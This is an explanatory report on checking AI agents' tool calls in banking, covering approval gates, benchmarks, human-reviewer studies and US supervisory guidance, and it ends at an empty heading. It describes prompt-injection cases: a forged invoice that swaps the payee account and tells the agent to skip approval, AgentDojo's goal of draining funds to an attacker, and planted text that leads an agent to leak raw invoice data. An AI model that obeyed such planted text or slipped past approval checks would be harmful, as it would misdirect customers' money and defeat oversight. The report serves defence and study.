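# Checking the tool calls of AI agents in banking and finance: automated controls beyond human approval

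## What is there to check when a bank's agent chooses a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and carries it out by calling software tools. While a chatbot can explain how a loan works, an agent with the right tools can look up the borrower, work out a rate and send the money. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, found no consensus on a definition and instead listed common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

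IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself which of those things to do. A bank can increase one without the other. For example, an agent that has a payment tool but follows a rigid script has a large action-space and little autonomy. IMDA also distinguishes tools that only read from tools that write. A tool call that alters records or moves money is a state-changing call, and mistakes in these calls are more expensive than mistakes in read-only calls.

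Financial firms have taken up agents quickly and given them little room. The best current figures come from the fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK conduct regulator, which they published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full questionnaire, with its detailed questions on agents. Among those 105, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The breakdown by freedom of action looks like this (a firm can appear in several rows):

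| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of participating firms used agents, or expected to within the year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the figures describe only these firms, not the whole sector.

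Other surveys give much higher numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, but EY's survey of 1,754 business and government leaders was not limited to finance. Much of the gap with the 2% is probably due to different definitions of autonomy. Under a loose definition, an agent that executes actions within predefined rules is autonomous, and nearly half of the UK firms have one. Automated checks matter most for these agents, because no person has to look at each action.

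### What a tool call contains

A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool. The model writes the tool's name and a value for each argument, such as the payee, account and amount for a payment tool. Ordinary software reads this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next call. A check meant to prevent harm has to act after the model writes the request and before the software runs the tool.

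Whether a tool call is right can depend on the customer's messages, the documents the agent has read, and the earlier calls and their results. For example, a payment of 250,000 dollars to a certain account is routine after the right person has approved it, but a serious breach before then. A check that covers only the tool's name and arguments cannot distinguish the two cases.

Banks already test the models they rely on. A validated tool is one that the bank has tested and approved for a stated use. For example, a team that validates a consumer credit score tests it on people who borrow for themselves, so its findings hold for such people. The validation assumes that someone will use the score only for the right cases. With an agent, the language model chooses the cases on each call, and the team did not test those choices when it validated the score.

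Checking permissions is similarly insufficient. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, observe that access control determines whether an identity may use a resource, but an agent with every necessary permission can still propose an impermissible amount or recipient. They also warn that limiting what a model may execute does not show that the model is fit for its intended use. A bank therefore needs assurance both that the model's actions are limited and that the model is fit for that use.

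A bank should test the agent as a whole, but the number of possible tool-call sequences is large. Seven tools allow 823,543 different sequences of seven calls, even before the arguments vary. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at its meetings with firms in late 2025 thought their traditional approach to validation, which emphasises how a model maps inputs to outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of the wider system.

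### A loan for a cutting machine

The possible errors are easier to see in an invented example. Alder Woodworks, a small furniture company owned by Dana Reyes, asks its bank for 250,000 dollars to buy a cutting machine from a supplier, Corbin Machinery. If the bank grants the loan, it pays Corbin directly. The bank's agent has seven tools: an identity lookup, a sanctions screen, a consumer credit score, a small-business credit score, a pricing model, an approval request and a supplier payment. Calls to the last two are state-changing, because the approval request creates a record and the payment moves money. The other five read or compute.

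The bank's written policy requires identity and sanctions checks on the borrower, its owner and the supplier before any scoring. Companies get the small-business score. A credit officer whose personal limit covers the amount must approve the loan, and the money must go to the account the customer named in the signed application. One correct sequence follows.

| Step | Tool | Main arguments | Result |
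|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity lookup | Alder, Reyes, Corbin | Records match |
| 2 | Sanctions screen | Alder, Reyes, Corbin | No matches |
| 3 | Small-business credit score | Alder's registration number and accounts | Within the lending range |
| 4 | Loan pricing | 250,000 dollars, five years, Alder's score | An interest rate |
| 5 | Approval request | Loan terms, Corbin, account ending 4410 | An officer with a 500,000 dollar limit approves |
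| 6 | Supplier payment | Corbin, account ending 4410, 250,000 dollars | Money sent |

A real bank would probably want more sign-offs than this for a loan of that size. The consumer score does not appear because it isn't needed in this case. Things can still go wrong even if all seven tools work perfectly.

**Unsuitable tool.** At step 3 the agent runs the consumer score on Reyes. The score is accurate, and Reyes is an excellent private borrower, but that is weak evidence on whether a furniture company can service $250,000 of debt. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents a banking test that includes the same problem. A customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's policy and transaction history require the agent to cancel it. The freeze would go through without an error message.

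**Wrong argument.** The agent correctly picks the pricing model but enters the wrong amount, 25,000 dollars, so it gets a valid price for a loan that nobody requested. Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments are separate skills, and *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in several everyday domains, scores them separately. A conversation passes only if the agent made every required call, supplied every required parameter and obtained exactly the expected outputs.

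**Missing earlier step.** The agent screens Alder and Reyes for sanctions, but not Corbin, and then goes on to the payment. None of the calls it made is wrong in itself, but the call to screen Corbin is missing. A check can find this error only by comparing the call history with a list of preconditions, the facts that must be established before a given call may run.

**Lack of authority.** Suppose a payment exceeds a branch officer's limit of 100,000 dollars, but the agent sends the approval request to that officer, who signs it. The agent has used the right tool, the figures are correct and an approval is on file, but the payment is unauthorised because the officer could not approve that amount.

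The target of a tool call can come from someone other than the customer. Corbin's invoice reaches the bank by email, but on the way a fraudster has replaced the bank details with an account ending 9071. The agent copies the number accurately into the payment call, where it will pass a format check. Its provenance, the record of where a value came from, reveals the problem, because the number came from an outside document and the policy requires the one in the customer's application. The fraudster might also add a sentence telling the agent to pay at once and skip the approval. This is prompt injection, text planted in material the agent reads in order to redirect its actions, but the false account number is enough for the fraud to work without it.

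These categories overlap somewhat. An account number from a forged invoice is also a wrong argument, but it has its own heading because finding it requires tracing where the value came from, not just inspecting it. Most of the nine authorisation attacks on financial agents listed by Gong and colleagues fit these categories. Their "amount overflow" is a wrong argument, "recipient substitution" is a changed target, and a missing approval or an expired mandate is a lack of authority. A replay, where one authorisation triggers two payments, is arguably also a lack of authority. Their list starts at the transaction, so it has no close counterpart to picking the wrong credit score. A bank that checks only its payments could therefore approve one that was based on the wrong score, because the supplier, amount and signature were all correct.

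### People, rules and the gate

The usual safeguard is human approval, in which a person reviews a proposed action and allows or refuses it. IMDA describes a range of arrangements. A person may approve every action, approve only at significant steps, approve only at critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or only observe and possibly audit afterwards. Escalation means sending a proposed action to a person instead of allowing or refusing it automatically.

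Banks had a rule of this kind, called maker-checker, long before language models. It bars whoever prepares a transaction from approving it. In the loan case, the agent is the maker and the credit officer is the checker. This keeps the agent from approving its own work, but as Gong and colleagues note, separating the roles does not tie the approval to the exact action that later runs. The officer could approve a payment to the account ending 4410, and the agent could then submit one to the account ending 9071. A bound approval prevents this because it is valid only for one exact action, with its payee, amount and expiry.

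A deterministic check is ordinary code that gives the same verdict whenever the inputs are the same, such as "Refuse a supplier payment if the amount exceeds the approver's limit." It isn't subject to fatigue, and instructions planted in text cannot override it. If the rule is wrong, though, the check will repeat the error every time. For questions that are hard to code, the alternative is a model checker, a second language model that judges the proposed call against the policy.

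A gate applies these checks. It sits between the agent and the tools and allows, refuses or escalates each call before it runs. It works only if the agent has no other route to the tools, and its decisions can only be as good as the information it has. To catch the missing sanctions screen, it needs a log of earlier calls, which is easy to keep. To catch the 25,000 dollar error, it needs a trustworthy copy of the amount in the application. To check the consumer score, it needs a written record of which borrowers each score is for. A strict gate can also block a legitimate call, which is known as a false refusal. If Corbin really has changed banks, a rule that accepts only the account in the application will hold up a legitimate payment.

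### Two test beds

Researchers try out such checks mostly on simulated tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) released a benchmark in which the agent works in customer service. The agent gets a written policy, a database and a set of read and write tools, and it talks to a customer played by another language model. There are 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode. Depending on the task, success can mean that the database ends in the right state, the agent gave the customer the right information, or certain required actions took place.

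None of those domains is a bank, but the later extension by Shi and colleagues is set in one. It has 97 tasks that need 9.5 tool calls on average, and the agent must search 698 documents to learn the rules and discover some of the tools. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that code alone grades all but one of the 97 tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the relevant documents, the best model still solved only about 40% of tasks on the first try, so finding the policy is only part of the difficulty.

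Grading only the final database can miss policy violations that matter in finance. If the agent skips the sanctions screen and Corbin turns out not to be sanctioned, the database can still end up correct, and the task counts as a success. It is therefore worth measuring the violation rate, the share of state-changing calls that break the written policy, alongside task success. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of the older retail conversations they examined, including critical errors in 12%, compared with 16% and 6% in telecom. *SEATauBench* (2026) used corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

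The benchmark's characteristic measure is pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024), the original version, introduced as the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent trials of a task, averaged across tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance of at least one success in *k*.) If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

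With three successes in four trials, pass^2 is 3/6, or one half, while pass@2 is 1. Pass^k distinguishes between agents that have the same average success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of about 66%. One that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^4 of 90%, and its failures are predictable. A bank that runs the same process thousands of times should care about this difference.

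AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), adds an attacker, which τ²-bench lacks. It gives the agent an ordinary user task and plants in the data its tools return an instruction that serves a different goal. The first version pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals in four settings, which yields 629 security cases. The banking setting has 11 tools, and its 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals yield 144 of these cases. In one user task, the customer asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file; one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. This is like the forged invoice, except that the attacker plants an instruction instead of quietly changing the number.

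Code checks the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the user's task was completed and whether the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It needs to be read alongside the share of user tasks the agent completes, since an agent too weak to pay a bill will also fail to carry out an attack. A low rate against a fixed set of attacks is also limited evidence of security because, as the benchmark's designers warn, it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against an attacker who adapts to it.

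## How well do human approvers catch a wrong action?

Researchers can test human approval much as they test software, by showing people a mix of right and wrong actions and counting how many of the wrong ones they approve. Two concerns are automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and approval fatigue, where people who face many requests stop paying close attention. Both would affect the credit officer in the loan example if the agent's request arrived after a hundred others that were fine.

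### Permission requests from agents

The largest test so far comes from programming. In manual mode, the programming agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if 99.5% were harmless. To measure attention, the experimenter has to know which requests are bad. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about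 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also ran its automated model checker on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937. The human testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943. This result is discouraging for banks that hope a human and a model will catch different errors.

Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code. A bank officer whose name is on a payment may well check more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout a session. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

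The evidence is mixed on whether reducing approvers' fatigue by sending them fewer requests would solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third group set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

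The third group saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but it blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. These counts imply that the group let through about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 40% for the group that reviewed every action. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which feature caused the difference.

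*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. Approvers will presumably give the least scrutiny to requests that look routine, including invoices that a competent fraudster has forged to look that way.

### What the approval screen leaves out

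Some errors will get past an attentive reviewer too, because the evidence isn't on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. Only the earlier steps reveal that the file contains forbidden data.

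In an experiment on how much the screen matters, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four versions of it, with 20 people per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
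| The same, plus the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last version linked the relevant log entries and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but added no facts. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain, since the 95% interval after statistical adjustment runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each version.

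In the loan example, a short request might read "Pay Corbin Machinery 250,000 dollars?" The officer can't spot any of the errors from that sentence alone.

| Error | What the officer needs to see |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the consumer score on Dana Reyes | Which score the agent used, and which borrowers the bank validated it for |
| The agent priced a loan of 25,000 dollars | The amount it entered, next to the amount in the signed application |
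| The agent never screened Corbin for sanctions | A list of the required checks, with the missing one marked |
| The payment exceeds the officer's limit | The officer's own limit, next to the amount |
| The account number came from a forged invoice | The source of the number, and the account in the application |

The missing sanctions screen is probably the hardest to notice, because an ordinary log lists only what happened.

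The evidence must also come from a source other than the agent. If the forged invoice has misled the agent, its summary will list the account ending 9071 as Corbin's. The officer may find the summary clear and convincing but have no independent reason to believe it. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate recorder captures the calls and their effects and never uses the agent's description of them.

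IMDA advises firms to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, instead of showing long logs or raw data. The experiment only partly supports this advice. The organised screen was quicker to use than the log, but the shortest screen did worst. Short requests help if they still include the facts that would change the decision.

### Loan officers who can override a model

People do better in studies of lending. The clearest of these studies is *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), a field experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. A scoring company gave these lenders a machine-generated score and a recommended credit line for each customer. The researchers randomly gave about half of the lenders a slider to move the credit line up or down, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

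Payment defaults fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without. Nearly all of the gain came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. The model did just as well without the slider for public companies and for private ones with social media accounts. Discretion made payment performance worse where lenders competed heavily for a customer. Sales orders also rose more in the slider group, so some lenders may have knowingly taken more risk to win business. The study covers only two months of outcomes, and trade credit differs from a bank loan.

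*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendation when the decision involved more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put in a database. Their contribution was smaller when there were more agency issues, which arise when an officer's interests differ from the lender's.

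In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on the riskier and more complex ones. This is compatible with the findings on trade creditors, who started from a model's recommendation and added what they knew, whereas human underwriting in the car-lending experiment competed with the algorithm. Relevant information that the model lacks can give people an advantage, but a loan's difficulty alone doesn't.

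A reviewer also has to disagree in the right cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, and were just as likely to follow it when the AI was discriminatory. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias, though the professionals' own biases still influenced decisions.

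In Tian Lu's field experiment on loan evaluation, which he describes in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), only some evaluators could see the main factors behind the model's recommendation. They didn't disagree with the model much more often than the others did, but their overrides were more selective and more effective, especially where the model's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Overall, collaboration between evaluators and the model reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, though excessive disagreement made decisions worse.

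Approving a tool call often differs from these tasks. A loan officer who knows the borrower can contribute new information, but one who only confirms that an account number matches the application is doing a check that code can do.

### The case for a human decision

The argument for human approval is strongest where no rule exists, because a bank writes its rules for the cases its staff foresaw. Suppose Alder's accounts show a terrible year because a flood closed the workshop, and the company has since won back its customers. The credit score may reflect the bad year but not the reason for it. An officer can visit the workshop, ask about the order book and decide that the loan is sound. If Corbin really has changed banks, someone can confirm it by calling a number the bank already holds. The slider experiment supports this argument, since discretion helped most with borrowers about whom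 the model had little information.

Someone also has to answer for the outcome. An officer can explain a decision, face questions about it and lose a job over it, while software can do none of these in the relevant sense. Financial rules may also require a responsible person. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. One objection is that an officer who signs after 16 seconds, on a screen without the relevant facts, becomes liable without having control. This is a good reason to give officers more time and better evidence, but it doesn't show that nobody should be responsible.

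A borrower whom the bank has refused may also want to explain the circumstances to someone who can change the decision, and may value this even if the answer is still no. Lu points out that wrongful rejections do real harm and argues that customers should be able to request explanations and correct inaccurate records. An appeal also gives the reviewer new information. Appeals tend to reveal wrongful refusals but not fraudulent payments, because a fraudster who has received a payment will not complain about it.

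Careful experts may also do much better than the average user in these experiments. Anthropic itself says its automated check is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. These arguments support human decisions where the person has something to contribute, enough time to do it, and the power to say no, but they don't require a person to approve every call.

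### The cost of approving every call

Suppose a hypothetical bank's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 50 (0.5%) are wrong, and human reviewers spend 30 seconds checking each call. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours, more than ten people could do in an eight-hour day without breaks. Each reviewer would see 960 calls in that day, about five of them wrong, an average of one error every 100 minutes.

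If the reviewers caught 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 7 and let 43 through. If they did as well as the people with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, they would stop about 38. But those people also refused 14% of legitimate requests, which here would mean about 1,400 false refusals a day. A bank's reviewers would probably refuse fewer legitimate calls and miss more bad ones, because they would meet only one error in 200 calls. Half of the requests in that study were violations, so its volunteers had much more reason to be suspicious.

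At an illustrative wage of 60 dollars an hour, the review costs 5,000 dollars a day. That is about 130 dollars per error stopped if the reviewers stop 38 errors, and about 700 dollars if they stop 7. Either amount could be well worth spending to stop an error in a 250,000-dollar supplier payment, but would be far too much for a wrongly formatted address.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that performs a customer service task in banking. Payments for the language model's text processing are often another 20 to 25%. The oversight figure is widely repeated as a share of an agent's cost, but it excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey attributes the article's cost estimates to its own analysis and doesn't explain how it arrived at this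 split.

The figure also doesn't assume that people check everything. For customer onboarding at a bank, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. Reviewing a smaller share saves money, but it then matters a great deal which cases are chosen. In the invented bank, a random tenth of the calls would contain only about 5 of the 50 errors.

### What makes reviewers better

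Showing approvers independent evidence has the most direct support as a way to improve agent approvals. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, showing them the exact arguments, the original instructions and a trustworthy history reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. The study was small and exploratory, but the improvement was large and grew with each addition of information. For credit decisions, Lu's results suggest that showing the model's reasons can help too. But explanations also carry a risk. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also gave them false confidence.

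The evidence for giving reviewers fewer requests is weaker. Anthropic's testers did worse late in their sessions, which suggests that shorter sessions and fewer trivial requests would help. But Yan's participants saw fewer requests and still approved more overreach. A lighter load gives reviewers more time to check each request, but they also need to know what to check for.

IMDA recommends training reviewers in the agent's common failures, making sure they have the expertise to judge its actions, and requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. These recommendations are sensible, but IMDA doesn't report tests of their effect. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. However, a low override rate is correct if the agent is nearly always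 right. Frequent overrides don't show that reviewers are catching the wrong actions either, since the professionals who rejected 45% of the AI's advice followed biased advice as often as fair advice.

A bank can avoid this problem by planting requests it knows to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic's experiment worked this way. It changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. With five planted errors per reviewer per day, a bank would have 100 known errors for each after 20 working days, enough to estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, including missing checks and swapped account numbers, or the bank will learn only how well its staff spot obvious mistakes. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but Anthropic's experiment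 couldn't test this because each tester saw only one planted command.

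## What do financial rules and supervisors ask for?

None of the main financial rules in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires a person to approve every action of an AI agent. A few laws require human approval for particular decisions, and European law often lets a borrower demand human review. One US securities rule requires automated checks on every order before it reaches the market. Most of what supervisors have published specifically about AI agents is guidance.

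A bank that breaks a statute or regulation can face penalties and lawsuits. Guidance describes practices that a supervisor considers sound, and a bank may choose others. Supervisors also write instructions for their examiners, the staff who inspect banks. These instructions create no duties for banks, but they indicate what an examiner is likely to look at.

### US guidance on models leaves out agents

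In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their official guidance on how banks should test credit scores and other models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published its version as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the same guidance as SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 from 2011, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

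The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The small-business credit score in the Alder Woodworks example fits this definition, and the pricing model probably does too. Code that refuses a payment above an officer's limit doesn't, because the agencies excluded deterministic rules that aren't based on such theories. They also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they considered too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers how a bank tests the small-business score, but not how it tests the agent that chooses between that score and the consumer one.

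Even where the guidance applies, it isn't binding. The OCC states that it will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, and it expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The exclusion applies only to this guidance, so laws on lending and payments still apply whatever software a bank uses, including agents.

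### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54, does cover agents. It announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Following an executive order, the US government now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the term here includes ordinary systems.

The OCC's framework creates no new duties. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

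The main principle of the OCC (2026) framework is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The agent's technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Sixteen components fall under six pillars. Purpose covers what the agent may do, and risk covers the consequences if its output or action is unsuitable. Control covers preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions, and oversight covers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. An examiner can use the resilience pillar to consider whether the bank could contain a failure and recover from it. Assurance covers evidence that the controls still work.

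The purpose pillar bears most directly on tool calls. Mayer Brown reports that a bank may state an agent's limits in testable terms and list which actions the agent can take alone and which need approval. An examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the bank approved the consumer score only for personal loans, but its agent runs the score on Dana Reyes for Alder's loan. The agent has acted outside its purpose even if Alder repays the loan on time. An examiner can establish this only if the bank wrote down the limit and logged the calls.

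The framework also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
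| 2. High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research help |
| 4. Low | Takes no direct action, has no customer or financial data, and is fully under human control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

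Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for assigning tiers: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its customer or financial impact, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the AI system came from, such as an outside vendor). Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the framework has no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, so a bank can't look up "Tier 1" to find out whether an officer must sign every payment.

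The Alder agent is hard to place in a single tier. Its work on the credit assessment resembles AI-assisted underwriting, which is in Tier 2. Its supplier payment would be in Tier 1 if the agent could send the money alone, but the bank requires an officer to approve it first. How much that approval should lower the risk rating depends on how carefully the officer checks the payment.

If a bank's risk assessment relies on human oversight, Crowell & Moring advise the bank to be ready to show evidence of that oversight, such as records of approvals and interventions. The framework warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, a reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject or stop an action, and a high volume of approvals may make oversight less effective. This is consistent with Anthropic's testers refusing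 less often as their sessions went on.

The OCC uses "human-in-the-loop" for approval before an action runs and "human-on-the-loop" for active monitoring by someone with a practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the choice between them may depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the action is reversible and how many actions there are. By these criteria, prior approval would suit a large payment to a new supplier but not thousands of small address corrections.

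The framework also includes automated controls. A bank can give the agent only the permissions its task requires, cap the number of actions it can take in a given period, and install circuit breakers that halt it under set conditions. These controls are useful because, as the National Law Review notes, an AI system can take harmful actions while running normally in a technical sense. A monitor that only checks whether the software is running would miss a stream of payments to the wrong account.

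### What happens if a bank ignores the guidance?

A federal regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars OCC examiners from formally criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with the OCC's guidance, and bars the OCC from taking enforcement action on that basis. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct.

Supervisors usually criticize a bank formally by issuing a "matter requiring attention", a problem that the bank must fix. Crowell & Moring report that, since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issue one only for a violation of a banking-related law or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. The second ground can apply before any loss occurs. Letting an agent pay small invoices without human approval does not in itself break a rule. But if a bank gives the agent access to all its funds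 with no limit on amounts, an examiner could have grounds to act.

This leaves banks considerable freedom, though perhaps less than the formal status of the documents suggests, because a bank that expects questions about its payment agent has an incentive to prepare answers that follow the framework. State-chartered banks have other examiners, but Steptoe notes that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own risk-based AI framework for state examiners in September 2026.

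### Binding duties in US lending and payments

US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it does not require a human to make the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant and give specific reasons or, in many cases, explain how to get them. The lender has 30 days to notify a consumer who has submitted a complete application. Similar rules apply to businesses with annual revenue of up to one million dollars. A larger business can get written reasons by requesting them within 60 days of the refusal.

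A statement that the applicant "did not reach the required score" is too vague under Regulation B. The lender has to give the main reasons that actually affected the decision. If the agent had refused Alder after running the consumer score, the true reason might be something in Dana Reyes's personal credit history. A letter citing Alder's weak cash flow would then be false, even if its cash flow was weak. To write an accurate letter, the bank needs a record of which score the agent used and what determined the result. Software can make the decision and draft the letter, as long as the reasons given are right.

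A few US rules do require people to approve a loan. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation O, a bank's board must approve loans above certain amounts to directors, executive officers and major shareholders, or to companies they control. A majority of the whole board must agree in advance, and the interested director may not take part. If Reyes sat on the bank's board, a loan to Alder could come under this rule, and an agent's approval could not replace the directors' votes, however accurate its credit assessment.

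Other laws make a person responsible without requiring that person to approve each action. A US bank must designate a compliance officer for its anti-money-laundering programme, but the officer doesn't have to look at every alert. Sanctions law prohibits payments to sanctioned parties and generally lets the bank choose how to screen for them. If the agent skips the sanctions check on Corbin and Corbin turns out to be sanctioned, the bank can be liable even though nobody intended the payment.

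Regulation E also governs many electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including the handling of unauthorised ones. Crowell & Moring observe that it may cover payments initiated by a customer's own AI agent, but that giving an agent access doesn't settle whether a disputed transfer was authorised. That also depends on factors such as the customer's instructions, how the agent accesses the account and who operates it. Commercial payments, such as the one to Corbin, need separate analysis.

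### International and UK guidance

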